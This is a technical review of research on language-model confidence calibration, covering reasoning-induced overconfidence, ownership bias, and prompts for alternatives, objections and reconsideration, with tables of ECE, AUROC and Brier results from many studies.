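Each cell gives the score for the direct prompt and then for the step-by-step prompt. The Brier scores look high, apparently because they add up the squared errors for all four options.

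ECE worsened for five of the seven models, most of all for the two LLaMA models. For GPT-4o it improved slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11. The last column helps explain the difference, as it covers only questions on which a model chose the same letter under both prompts. Accuracy on these questions was therefore identical, and only the probabilities could change ECE. It rose for every model, including GPT-4o. The two OpenAI models did better on the full test because reasoning improved their accuracy enough to outweigh the inflated probabilities.

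Probabilities generally rose more in subjects that require reasoning, most of them scientific. In subjects that require little reasoning, such as history and moral disputes, the step-by-step prompt barely changed accuracy and often lowered it, but the probabilities assigned to wrong answers still rose considerably.

Fu and colleagues don't report AUROC, so the effect on discrimination is uncertain. The average probabilities of right and wrong answers moved closer together, which suggests that discrimination may have worsened. However, if right answers still tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones, recalibration could correct much of the calibration error.

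### Why the last token looks so certain

Michael and colleagues noted that written reasoning biases token probability toward the letter it names. This happens because a model computes the probability of each token from all the text before it, including text it has just written. With the direct prompt, that text is the instructions, the question and the options. With the step-by-step prompt, it also includes the model's own argument, which usually favors one option and so makes that option's letter more probable.

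The model's uncertainty hasn't gone away, but it now lies mostly in which argument the model happens to write. If $q$ is the question, $r$ a piece of reasoning and $a$ an answer, the overall probability that the model gives the answer is

$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,r)$$

Suppose a model argues for C in six replies out of ten and for B in the other four, and gives the final letter a probability of 99% every time. The overall probability of C is then about 60%, but the token probability in any single reply is 99%, whichever answer it gives. Sampling several replies and counting how often the answers agree would recover the 60%.

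In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and a content-moderation set of texts to label safe or unsafe. For each item they sampled 64 replies with reasoning. In 95% to nearly 100% of the replies, depending on the model and the data, the model gave its final letter or label a probability above 99%. Yet the smallest model answered only 67% of the CommonsenseQA test questions correctly.

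The researchers then tested whether the model evaluates the answer when it produces the final token or just extracts it from the reasoning. They took an item that the model had answered with near certainty and kept the question, but replaced the reasoning with reasoning the model had written for a different item, which led to a different answer. If the model were judging the question afresh at the final token, it should have kept its old answer or at least given the new one a lower probability.

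Between 92% and 100% of the answers flipped to match the borrowed reasoning, and the models were again almost certain of their new answers. This is strong evidence for extraction, because the borrowed reasoning wasn't about the question. It doesn't show that any argument would persuade a model. If the borrowed reasoning named an answer near its end, the models could have just copied it. Removing the conclusion would show how much the rest of the argument matters.

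Two examples from Fu and colleagues suggest that extraction doesn't fully explain the model's confidence after reasoning. In one, a model had to say which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. In its reasoning, it wrongly classed all four as symptoms, which left no conclusion to extract. It still chose the right letter, with a probability about ten percentage points higher than without reasoning. In the other, the reasoning was coherent but wrong, and the chosen letter had a probability of 94%, compared with more than 99% after correct reasoning. Differences of that size could still help to find errors, but two selected examples can't show how often they occur.

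Some step-by-step reasoning may also defend an answer that the model would have given anyway. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models mostly give the same answer with and without reasoning when they start with what the paper calls a strong belief. In those cases, the reasoning raises the answer's token probability but has little effect on which answer the model gives.

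Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way of training reasoning models, doesn't fix this overconfidence. It strengthens replies that reach the right answer, but if nearly all of a model's replies end in a token with a probability above 99%, it has hardly any cautious replies to strengthen. In tests by Yaldiz and colleagues, this training raised the smallest model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 67% to 74% but only lowered its ECE from 0.299 to 0.244. A version that also trained the final token directly, pulling it toward equal probabilities whenever the answer was wrong, had similar accuracy and an ECE of 0.160.

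### Whether stated confidence rises too

When a model states its confidence, it writes a separate number or phrase after the answer. The near certainty of the answer token doesn't simply carry over to that statement. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines where stated confidence comes from by changing a model's internal activations at different points in the text. It reports that changes just before the answer, where the model computes the answer's first token, did not affect the confidence the model later stated. The signal that did affect it appeared after the answer, which the paper interprets as a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

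That evaluation could still go wrong because the model's argument remains in the text it works from. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) offer some evidence that answering and rating in one reply causes problems. They studied open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and looked for directions in the models' activations, which are patterns that grow stronger or weaker as some quantity changes. They found one direction that tracked how often the model answered a question correctly and another that tracked its stated confidence.

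Miao and Ungar compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if unrelated and −1 if opposite. When the model only rated its chance of answering correctly, without solving the problem, similarity reached +0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination", and their correction method asks for confidence in a separate run.

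The contrast is less clear than its name suggests, because the two figures come from different layers of one model, Qwen2.5-7B before instruction tuning. Both are measurements of the model's activations, not the numbers a user would see. The combined prompt adds an answer as well as any reasoning, so the experiment can't establish whether an argument caused the reversal.

Evidence from models' stated confidence is limited. On tasks with several correct solutions, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that models using short reasoning kept stating high confidence as tasks became more complex, even though they found a much smaller share of the solutions. With long reasoning, confidence fell on the more complex tasks. Short reasoning therefore doesn't seem to make a model cautious when it should be, but this doesn't establish that it raises confidence above what the same model would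 state without reasoning.

### Defending an answer before rating it

The most direct test would have a model answer a question, explain why the answer is right, and then state its confidence. It would compare these runs with others that keep the same answers but skip the explanation. No published study seems to have made this comparison in isolation, although several come close.

*Cycles of Thought* (2024) contains a prompt close to the kind this section covers. The model gets a question and a candidate answer and must explain "why this answer could be correct". However, the paper uses these explanations for a different purpose, measuring the model's confidence by how stable they are.

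The rating scales in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) would help in a proper test because the model separately rates how confidently it could defend the answer if challenged and how likely the answer is to be true. The single question "how confident are you?" mixes the two. Writing a fluent defense beforehand might reasonably raise the first rating, since the model would then have an argument to use, but it would be a problem if the second rating also rose without new evidence.

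An older experiment shows that an explanation can strongly affect token probability. *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning* (2023) had text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, write explanations for example questions and then measured the probability of the answer after each explanation. That probability averaged 99.96%. The paper also reports better calibration when these explanations, rather than human-written ones, served as worked examples for new questions. Higher confidence can therefore accompany better calibration, at least if the examples also help the model answer correctly. However, giving a model worked examples for other questions is quite different from having it defend the answer under review.

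*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that giving models arguments for only one side of a controversial two-sided question shifted their answers toward that side. This resembles the human experiments in which the experimenter picks the claim. Because such questions often have no agreed answer, the result can't show whether the arguments made the models worse calibrated.

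Running the missing test on a small model could easily give a misleading result. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage. A supporting reason can hardly raise confidence that is already at 99%, so a finding of no change would resemble the result in people but occur because the model's confidence had little room to rise.

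To isolate the effect of a defense, the experimenter has to hold the answer fixed and vary only the text between the answer and the confidence rating. Some runs should contain neutral text of the same length, such as a restatement of the question, and others should have the model defend an answer that the experimenter picked. Comparing confidence before and after the reasoning would not be enough. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a rating given before reasoning estimates whether the model will solve the question, while a later rating concerns one particular answer. After a model works through a valid proof, its confidence ought to be higher than it was at the start.

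### Answers in the model's own turn

A model's stated confidence in an answer can rise even without an argument, because the answer appears to be its own. A chat model receives a conversation as text, with markers that separate the user's messages from its own replies. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed identical answers in either the user's message or the model's reply and asked the model to rate them.

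In the ordinary version, the user asks a multiple-choice question, the answer appears as the model's reply, and the user then asks how confident the model is that "your answer" is correct. In the reframed version, the user gives the question and an answer in a single message and asks how confident the model is that "the answer" is correct. The researchers tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the word "true" when asked whether the answer was right, as a percentage, and as a phrase from "very low" to "very high".

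| Measure | Extra confidence in the model's own turn | ECE, own turn → user's message | Brier score, own turn → user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 0.288 → 0.190 | 0.297 → 0.208 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.608 → 0.429 | 0.547 → 0.352 |
| Phrase | 26.8 points | 0.501 → 0.240 | 0.433 → 0.181 |

These are averages over the six models. The paper's headline figure of up to 26% higher confidence is the result with phrases. The difference varied widely between models. With phrases, Qwen3-30B was 46 points more confident in answers that appeared in its own turn, while the difference for Llama 3.1-70B was under three points. GPT-5.2, a more recent commercial model, was also more confident in answers in its own turn, by 8, 11 and 22 points on the three measures.

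Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias, where an answer counts as the model's own if it appears in the model's turn. They put all four options there, one after another, including those the model would not have chosen.

This design also makes the improvement in calibration look more impressive than it is. Three of the four options are always wrong, so a calibrated model's confidence should average 25% per option, for a total of 100%. Depending on the measure, the models' confidence totaled 198% to 315% for answers in their own turn and 135% to 243% for answers in the user's message. When confidence is this much too high, almost anything that lowers it will improve calibration. A model that stated 25% for every option would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. After reframing, the average Brier score was slightly better than 0.1875 when confidence was measured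 with phrases, and worse with the other two measures.

In ordinary use, a model rates only the answer it has chosen. On this test, those answers were right between 58% and 83% of the time. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 95% and its accuracy is 80%. If reframing lowered its confidence by 27 points, to 68%, the model would go from 15 points overconfident to 12 points underconfident.

The researchers also found some evidence that the benefit extends beyond this design. They tested math problems, questions about common misconceptions and a version of MMLU without options, using one answer per question. Average ECE was between 0.06 and 0.18 lower when the answer was in the user's message than when it was in the model's own turn. They don't report AUROC, a measure of discrimination, and their plots show little separation between right and wrong answers. But for one group of wrong answers,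 confidence was close to zero in the user's message and as high as 60% in the model's own turn, so reframing may sometimes lower confidence in wrong answers.

The paper contrasts ownership bias with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, which should have raised confidence in the user's answers. That comparison is weak because the reframed message never says that the user believes the answer. Besides changing the answer's position, the reframing also changes "your answer" to "the answer" and turns a conversation of several messages into a single message. Each of these changes may have contributed to the result.

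Reframing is still easy to try. A developer can collect the answer in one conversation, paste it with the question into a user message in a new conversation, and ask for confidence there. If the model reasoned before answering, the developer can paste either the whole reply or only the answer, a choice the study didn't test. Pasting the whole reply changes only who appears to have written it, while pasting only the answer also removes the argument from the model's context. Comparing the two on questions with known answers would help separate the effect of ownership from the effect of the argument.

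Moving an answer into the user's message can't remove a model's tendency to find its own mistakes plausible. Kim and Kang had models rate their confidence in supplied answers without telling them who wrote each one. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. *Wired for Overconfidence* found that replacing a wrong answer in the model's turn with the right one sharply reduced the model's preference for a high confidence number in some cases. Both studies used fairly small models, but they suggest that this tendency limits how much reframing can help. Seeing an earlier answer can also affect confidence in later rounds. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that confidence rose by 0.21 when a model could see its first answer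 while reconsidering it.

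## Prompts that ask for alternatives, objections or a second look

People tend to neglect the case against the answer they favor, and the more promising techniques for improving people's calibration had them consider that case. Several papers on language models cite this research, but their prompts differ considerably. A model may have to name other possible answers, argue against the answer it chose, or simply reconsider.

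These requests can affect confidence in different ways. Naming rival answers gives the model other options to assign probability to. An objection adds text that counts against the chosen answer. A request to reconsider lets the model change its answer, which may raise or lower accuracy. A benefit from one kind of prompt is therefore weak evidence that the others will help.

### Several guesses in one reply

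In 2023, Tian and colleagues tested a prompt that asks a model for its two or four "best guesses and the probability that each is correct". They took the guess the model rated most probable as its answer. They compared the prompt to the human technique of considering the opposite, citing Lord, Lepper and Preston. The resemblance is loose because the prompt forbade explanations, so the model listed rival answers without giving reasons for or against them.

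The test covered five chat models of the time and three question sets: trivia (TriviaQA), science exams (SciQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Each cell in the table gives the ECE with one guess, followed by the ECE with four.

| Model | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.068 → 0.054 | 0.234 → 0.065 | 0.389 → 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.024 → 0.041 | 0.201 → 0.056 | 0.350 → 0.198 |
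| Claude 1 | 0.049 → 0.075 | 0.265 → 0.151 | 0.440 → 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.072 → 0.072 | 0.204 → 0.048 | 0.345 → 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.071 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.105 | 0.386 → 0.231 |

Asking for four guesses reduced expected calibration error (ECE) for every model on science and misconception questions, where a single guess had high ECE. On trivia, where a single guess was already well calibrated, asking for four worsened calibration for GPT-4 and Claude 1 and had little effect on the other models. We would expect this pattern if listing guesses mostly lowers confidence.

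Tian and colleagues reported an "AUC" that is different from AUROC. It summarizes accuracy as the model answers a growing share of the questions, starting with those it is most confident about. It rises when accuracy rises, even if confidence gets no better at ranking the answers. When models gave four guesses, the AUC fell on TruthfulQA for all five models, for example from 0.545 to 0.455 for ChatGPT. On the science questions, it rose for two models, fell for two and stayed the same for one.

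On the science questions, recalibrating Claude 2's single-guess confidence with temperature scaling cut its ECE from 0.204 to 0.054, close to the 0.048 that four guesses gave without scaling. With scaling applied to both, the single guess had the better Brier score (0.201 compared with 0.216).

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested the same kind of prompt in a wider comparison, with less favorable results. No prompt was consistently best across models and question sets, the benefits were smaller with GPT-4, and AUROC stayed fairly close to chance on average.

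For GPT-3.5, asking for several guesses was the best of the five prompts. Compared with a plain request for confidence, it lowered ECE from 0.41 to 0.18 and raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65, averaged over five question sets. AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.74 on questions about dates but fell from 0.65 to 0.59 on school arithmetic.

Repeated sampling was better at finding errors. When Xiong and colleagues drew five step-by-step replies from GPT-3.5 and used the share that agreed as the confidence score, AUROC averaged 0.73, with an ECE of 0.19. They also combined the two methods on GPT-4, asking for several guesses five times and fitting probabilities to the order in which the guesses appeared. This lowered average ECE to 0.069 but left AUROC at 0.68.

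### Rating rival answers separately

When a model lists several guesses with probabilities in one reply, it can make the probabilities add up to 100% by simple arithmetic, whether or not it has any basis for preferring one answer to another. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, avoid this problem by having the model rate each answer independently, without showing it the other ratings. They call the rival answers distractors.

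In their example, a model that knows little about Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The claims can't both be true, so the total of 120% shows that the model accepts claims on this subject too easily. Dividing each rating by the total gives 0.60 / 1.20, or 50% for each year. If a third year also received 60%, each would get 33%.

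The full formula for the confidence in a chosen answer, which the model rated at $c_0$, is

$$\hat c_0=\frac{c_0}{\max\left(1,\;c_0+\sum_j c_j\,u_j\,k_j\right)}$$

where $c_j$ is the rating of rival $j$. The weight $u_j$ is low if the rival repeats other rivals, and $k_j$ is low if it doesn't contradict the chosen answer. Without these weights, "1990" and "the year 1990" would count as two separate rivals. A small additional model, trained to judge whether one statement implies or contradicts another, supplies both weights. They matter a great deal: in a trivia test with Qwen3-8B, removing them raised ECE from 0.171 to 0.358.

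Because the divisor is never less than 1, the method can lower confidence but never raise it. If the chosen answer gets 60% and its only rival gets 20%, the confidence stays at 60%. So the division alone can't help an underconfident model.

Sieck and colleagues used the same division with students, whose confidence fell most when the wrong option was plausible. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found something similar when they had Qwen3-8B rate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and added up the ratings for each question. The totals tended to be higher on questions the model had answered wrongly, so dividing confidence by the total should lower it more for wrong answers than for right ones.

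The complete method averages this divided rating with the share of sampled replies that agree with the answer. The table shows ECE and then AUROC for each approach. The first four models answered trivia questions, and the last two answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models.

| Model | Chosen answer rated alone | Guesses rated in one list | Rivals rated separately | Separate ratings and sampling |
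|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.341 / 0.604 | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 / 0.720 | 0.538 / 0.596 | 0.084 / 0.806 | 0.177 / 0.835 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 / 0.826 | 0.146 / 0.678 | 0.168 / 0.845 | 0.044 / 0.864 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 / 0.702 | 0.254 / 0.786 | 0.218 / 0.791 | 0.121 / 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.338 / 0.632 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
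| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.535 / 0.566 | 0.105 / 0.662 | 0.088 / 0.762 |

Dividing the chosen answer's rating by the rivals' ratings improved both ECE and AUROC for all six models, compared with rating the chosen answer alone. Platt scaling could have matched the improvement in ECE but not in AUROC. Division also helped with longer texts, cutting ECE from 0.433 to 0.191 and raising AUROC from 0.625 to 0.681 on individual claims in biographies that Qwen3-8B had written.

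The comparison with the list of guesses is not entirely fair, because the list uses percentages the model wrote, whereas the other columns use the token probability of "yes" when the model judged whether an answer was correct. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also ran a version for users who can see only a model's text. It took the candidate answers from the list prompt, discarded their percentages, and asked for a new percentage for each answer separately. Both approaches then used the same candidates and written percentages.

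| Model | Guesses rated in one list | Same guesses rated separately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.338 / 0.632 | 0.213 / 0.607 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.535 / 0.566 | 0.208 / 0.595 |

Separate ratings greatly reduced ECE here but barely changed AUROC, which fell slightly for GPT-4.1 and rose slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agreement across ten samples alone gave an AUROC of about 0.75 for both models. Repeated sampling was therefore the better way to find errors on these questions for a user without access to token probabilities, although the distractor method gave more realistic confidence scores once it also included some sampling.

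Drawing more samples doesn't make the distractors redundant, at least when token probabilities are available. On trivia with Qwen3-8B, the complete method, with five distractors and five samples, outperformed agreement across 100 samples. It used about 32% more computation than drawing ten samples.

*Cycles of Thought* weighs reasons for the possible answers as well as the answers themselves. Its method samples several explanations $e_n$ for a question $q$ and has the model estimate how well each one follows from the question, which gives a weight $\rho_n$. The confidence in answer $a$ is the weighted average of its token probability after each explanation:

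$$\hat p(a\mid q)=\sum_n \frac{\rho_n}{\sum_m \rho_m}\,P(a\mid q,e_n)$$

One method gives an answer high confidence only if plausible explanations lead to it and few lead elsewhere. This avoids the false certainty that comes from judging confidence by the answer token after a single chain of reasoning. On five multiple-choice datasets with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, the method had a better average AUROC than the other methods tested, which included asking for a list of guesses. The benefit was clearest on complex questions.

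### Objections to the chosen answer

Michael and colleagues suggest that prompting a model to criticize its own answer could reduce overconfidence, but they did not test this. Few studies have directly tested it by having a model write an objection to its answer before stating its confidence, and one of the studies that comes closest doesn't measure confidence.

In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) followed GPT-4o's answers with the question in the title. In one conversation, GPT-4o had chosen the patient most likely to have a disorder of the Glianorex, an organ that other researchers invented to test whether models recognize the limits of their knowledge. When asked the follow-up question, it replied that the disorder appeared to be fictional.

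In another conversation, the model at first gave only supporting evidence for the "too much choice" effect, in which people with more options are less likely to choose or less happy with their choice. After the follow-up, it described the controversy over the effect, which had averaged close to zero across 50 experiments. Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results, and got comparable results with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

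The question can evidently bring out relevant knowledge that the first answer left out, which is what Koriat and colleagues hoped objections would do for people. But Hills chose cases where the first answer had a known flaw. In both the gender-stereotype and Glianorex conversations that Hills reproduces, the model begins its reply to the follow-up by agreeing that it could be wrong. If a model agrees just as readily after a right answer, its agreement can't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

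*Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, uses a blunter prompt that puts "I don't think your answer is right" before the request for confidence. This sentence gives no reason, so a test of objections could use it as the control that only suggests an error.

### How far disagreement should move a model

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured how much confidence a model loses when it is contradicted and compared this with how much it should lose. In their main experiments, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice, supposedly from a second model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and chose again. In half of the conditions it could see its first answer, and in the other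 half they replaced that answer with "xx". They measured confidence by token probability, after temperature scaling.

The right amount of change follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. The model's confidence in its first answer should become

$$\frac{0.80\times0.30}{0.80\times0.30+0.20\times0.70}\approx0.63$$

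This is a drop of 17 points. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence an average of 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, confidence would fall from 80% to about 37%, and the model would switch answers. Advice that agreed with the model moved its confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

Even advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy made the model switch answers more than half the time, unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. On a question with two options, such advice is no better than a coin toss and should have no effect.

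Showing the model its own first answer had the opposite effect. The table gives the model's average confidence in that answer, relative to the ideal, in percentage points.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

When the model could see its first answer, as in an ordinary chat, its initial overconfidence partly offset its overreaction to opposing advice. It still gave that advice about twice as much weight as it should have, and its final confidence was nine points too high. It switched answers after opposing advice 39% of the time, compared with 85% when its first answer was hidden.

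The researchers tested whether any visible answer would produce this resistance. When they told the model that the visible answer came from a different model, it switched about as often as when the answer was hidden. GPT-4o also kept answers more often when it could see them, and it gave opposing advice too much weight. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, kept visible answers more often too, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence updates because OpenAI doesn't expose the necessary probabilities.

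These results suggest how a prompt for objections could overcorrect. A model that follows the instruction will write an objection whether its answer is right or wrong, so only the strength of the objection is evidence that the answer is wrong. A model that loses confidence after any objection, however weak, will become less confident in its right answers as well as its wrong ones, which lowers average confidence without improving AUROC.

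This is still an inference, because Kumaran and colleagues tested advice from a supposed second model, not objections that a model wrote itself. If models do overweight their own objections, the risk should be greatest when the answer is also moved into the user's message, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did. Moving it removes the confidence boost a model gets from seeing its own answer, which would otherwise offset part of the drop in confidence.

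Disagreement does not always lower confidence. *CRAwDAD* (2025) found that models defending an answer in two-model debates did not become less confident after criticism. In a case study from *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026), a model's confidence rose over several turns of user feedback while it kept its answer, then dropped sharply once it switched to a wrong one, so the drop was a useful warning in this case.

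### Asking the model to think again

A model may respond to a request to reconsider as if its answer had faults, even though the request doesn't tell it to look for any. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, had three models answer 187 questions about cause and effect and 250 about whether an argument is logically valid. After each answer, they wrote "Please think again carefully". Every question had two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer always corrected it.

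| Model | Questions | First answers right | Second answers right | Right when kept | Right when changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Causes | 67% | 66% | 70% | 45% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Causes | 70% | 60% | 89% | 42% |
| Mistral Large 2 | Causes | 68% | 45% | 100% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | Logic | 62% | 66% | 68% | 61% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Logic | 66% | 45% | 93% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 2 | Logic | 68% | 33% | 80% | 32% |

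Thinking again improved accuracy in only one of the six cases and severely reduced it in three. On the logic questions, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 98% of its wrong answers but abandoned 83% of its right ones. It began with about 165 right answers and 85 wrong ones, abandoned about 137 and corrected about 83, and finished with about 111 right.

A user who asked GPT-4 Turbo to think again only after spotting a mistake would see it correct nearly every mistake, but would never see the harm the prompt does when the first answer was right. Pawitan and Holmes compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its handler.

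Whether a model keeps its answer does carry some information. GPT-4 Turbo's 30 or so unchanged logic answers were 93% right. But it changed so many answers that this signal was weak overall. Treating "kept" as high confidence and "changed" as low confidence gives an AUROC of

$$\frac{1+0.17-0.02}{2}=0.575$$

because the model kept 17% of its right answers and 2% of its wrong ones. Its stated confidence was even less useful on these questions. It gave every answer a score of 100, for an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

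Xiong and colleagues used a similar signal with GPT-3.5. They added misleading hints such as "I think the answer might be ..." and checked how often the answer stayed the same. With five such prompts per question, AUROC averaged 0.70, much better than the 0.56 from one stated confidence after step-by-step reasoning. Sampling five times without hints did slightly better, at 0.73, so the hints seem to have added nothing.

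The wording and timing of the request also matter. Pawitan and Holmes tried a more neutral request, which explained that they always ask models to double-check. In some runs they sent it only after the model had stated its confidence. On the questions about causes, Mistral Large 2 kept 13% of its answers after the simple request and 98% when the neutral request followed a confidence score. GPT-4 Turbo kept 39% and 65%. A measure of confidence based on how often a model keeps its answers would therefore give very different results with these two prompts.

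The neutral request, sent after the model had given a confidence score, did not improve accuracy either, and it made both models more confident. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 67%, while the share of its answers with a confidence of at least 95 rose from 40% to 66%. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 71% to 65%, while its share of answers at or above 95 rose from 78% to 84%.

In the same data, GPT-4 Turbo's confidence scores became better at identifying weak answers after the second look, though partly because the model had replaced some good answers with bad ones. Its first scores were almost uninformative, because 72% of answers scored 95 or higher were right, compared with 71% of those scored lower. After the second look, the figures were 68% and 45%.

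### Asking the model to criticize its confidence

The prompts so far ask the model to reconsider its answer. *CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a self-critique prompt that has the model reassess the question and its own reasoning, look for ambiguities and logical gaps, and then revise both its answer and its stated confidence. The table shows results for two models of about seven billion parameters, one of them trained on long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. ComparisonQA tests single facts, StrategyQA requires combining several facts, and MATH-Perturb contains altered mathematics problems.

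| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ComparisonQA | 69.7% → 68.4% | 0.195 → 0.238 | 0.628 → 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | StrategyQA | 65.1% → 62.9% | 0.226 → 0.238 | 0.612 → 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-Perturb | 37.8% → 37.4% | 0.609 → 0.610 | 0.571 → 0.578 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | ComparisonQA | 52.4% → 52.3% | 0.326 → 0.327 | 0.598 → 0.602 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | StrategyQA | 58.5% → 57.6% | 0.261 → 0.278 | 0.559 → 0.541 |
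| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-Perturb | 65.1% → 65.1% | 0.480 → 0.516 | 0.274 → 0.271 |

Self-critique raised ECE in all six cases, though some of the increases were tiny, and AUROC never moved by more than 0.02. The AUROC of 0.27 in the last row means that the model was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and self-critique did not correct this.

Zong and colleagues also repeated the critique for up to five rounds with four models, showing each model all of its earlier attempts. On average, calibration and discrimination improved slightly in mathematics and worsened on factual questions, probably because a model can recheck a calculation step by step but can't recover a fact it doesn't know by thinking longer.

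The averages combine opposite trends. Llama's confidence fell over the rounds on every question set the researchers plotted, while Qwen's rose. The two reasoning models were generally steadier. The same instruction to be critical can lower one model's confidence and raise another's, so a developer can't assume it will reduce overconfidence.

Criticism was more useful when it came from a better-informed source. In the same study, GPT-4o compared Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning with a reference solution and explained whether Qwen2.5-7B's confidence was too high or too low. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 2,000 of these critiques, its ECE on StrategyQA fell from 0.226 to 0.179 and its AUROC rose from 0.612 to 0.644. A model criticizing itself has no reference solution and may repeat the mistake that produced the wrong answer.

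A fresh conversation might make that less likely. Xiong and colleagues tested self-probing, in which the model sees the question and a "possible answer" in a new chat, analyzes the answer briefly, and states how likely it is to be correct. They based the method on the observation that people find other people's errors more easily than their own. Of the prompts they tried on GPT-4, this one improved most consistently on a plain request for confidence. The result is consistent with later evidence that models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own, although self-probing also changes the position of the answer and adds an analysis.

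Most of these results come from small models or models released in 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be better at criticizing their own answers. Evidence from coding is mixed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that asking agents to look for bugs reduced ECE for its GPT and Claude agents and raised AUROC for Claude and Gemini, but hardly changed AUROC for GPT.

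## Experiments on the length and content of a model's reasoning

A reasoning model does much of what the earlier prompts are meant to elicit, even without those prompts. Before answering, it may compare several answers, check a calculation or drop one line of argument for another. Researchers can switch this reasoning off, edit it or lengthen it to see how the model's confidence changes.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary ones in almost every comparison. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that more thinking made a model overconfident. The first study compared models that reason with models that don't, while the second varied how much a model reasoned, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict. The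 studies also differ in what they count as confidence and in how much the models knew about the questions.

### Switching the reasoning on

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary chat models from the same families. They gave every model the same prompt, which required it to work through the question, assess its confidence, and choose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). Two of the six question sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain short factual questions on which reasoning improves accuracy only a little, so more correct answers alone can't explain better calibration on these sets.

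| Ordinary → reasoning | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 0.169 → 0.079 | 0.673 → 0.778 | 0.370 → 0.246 | 0.600 → 0.710 |

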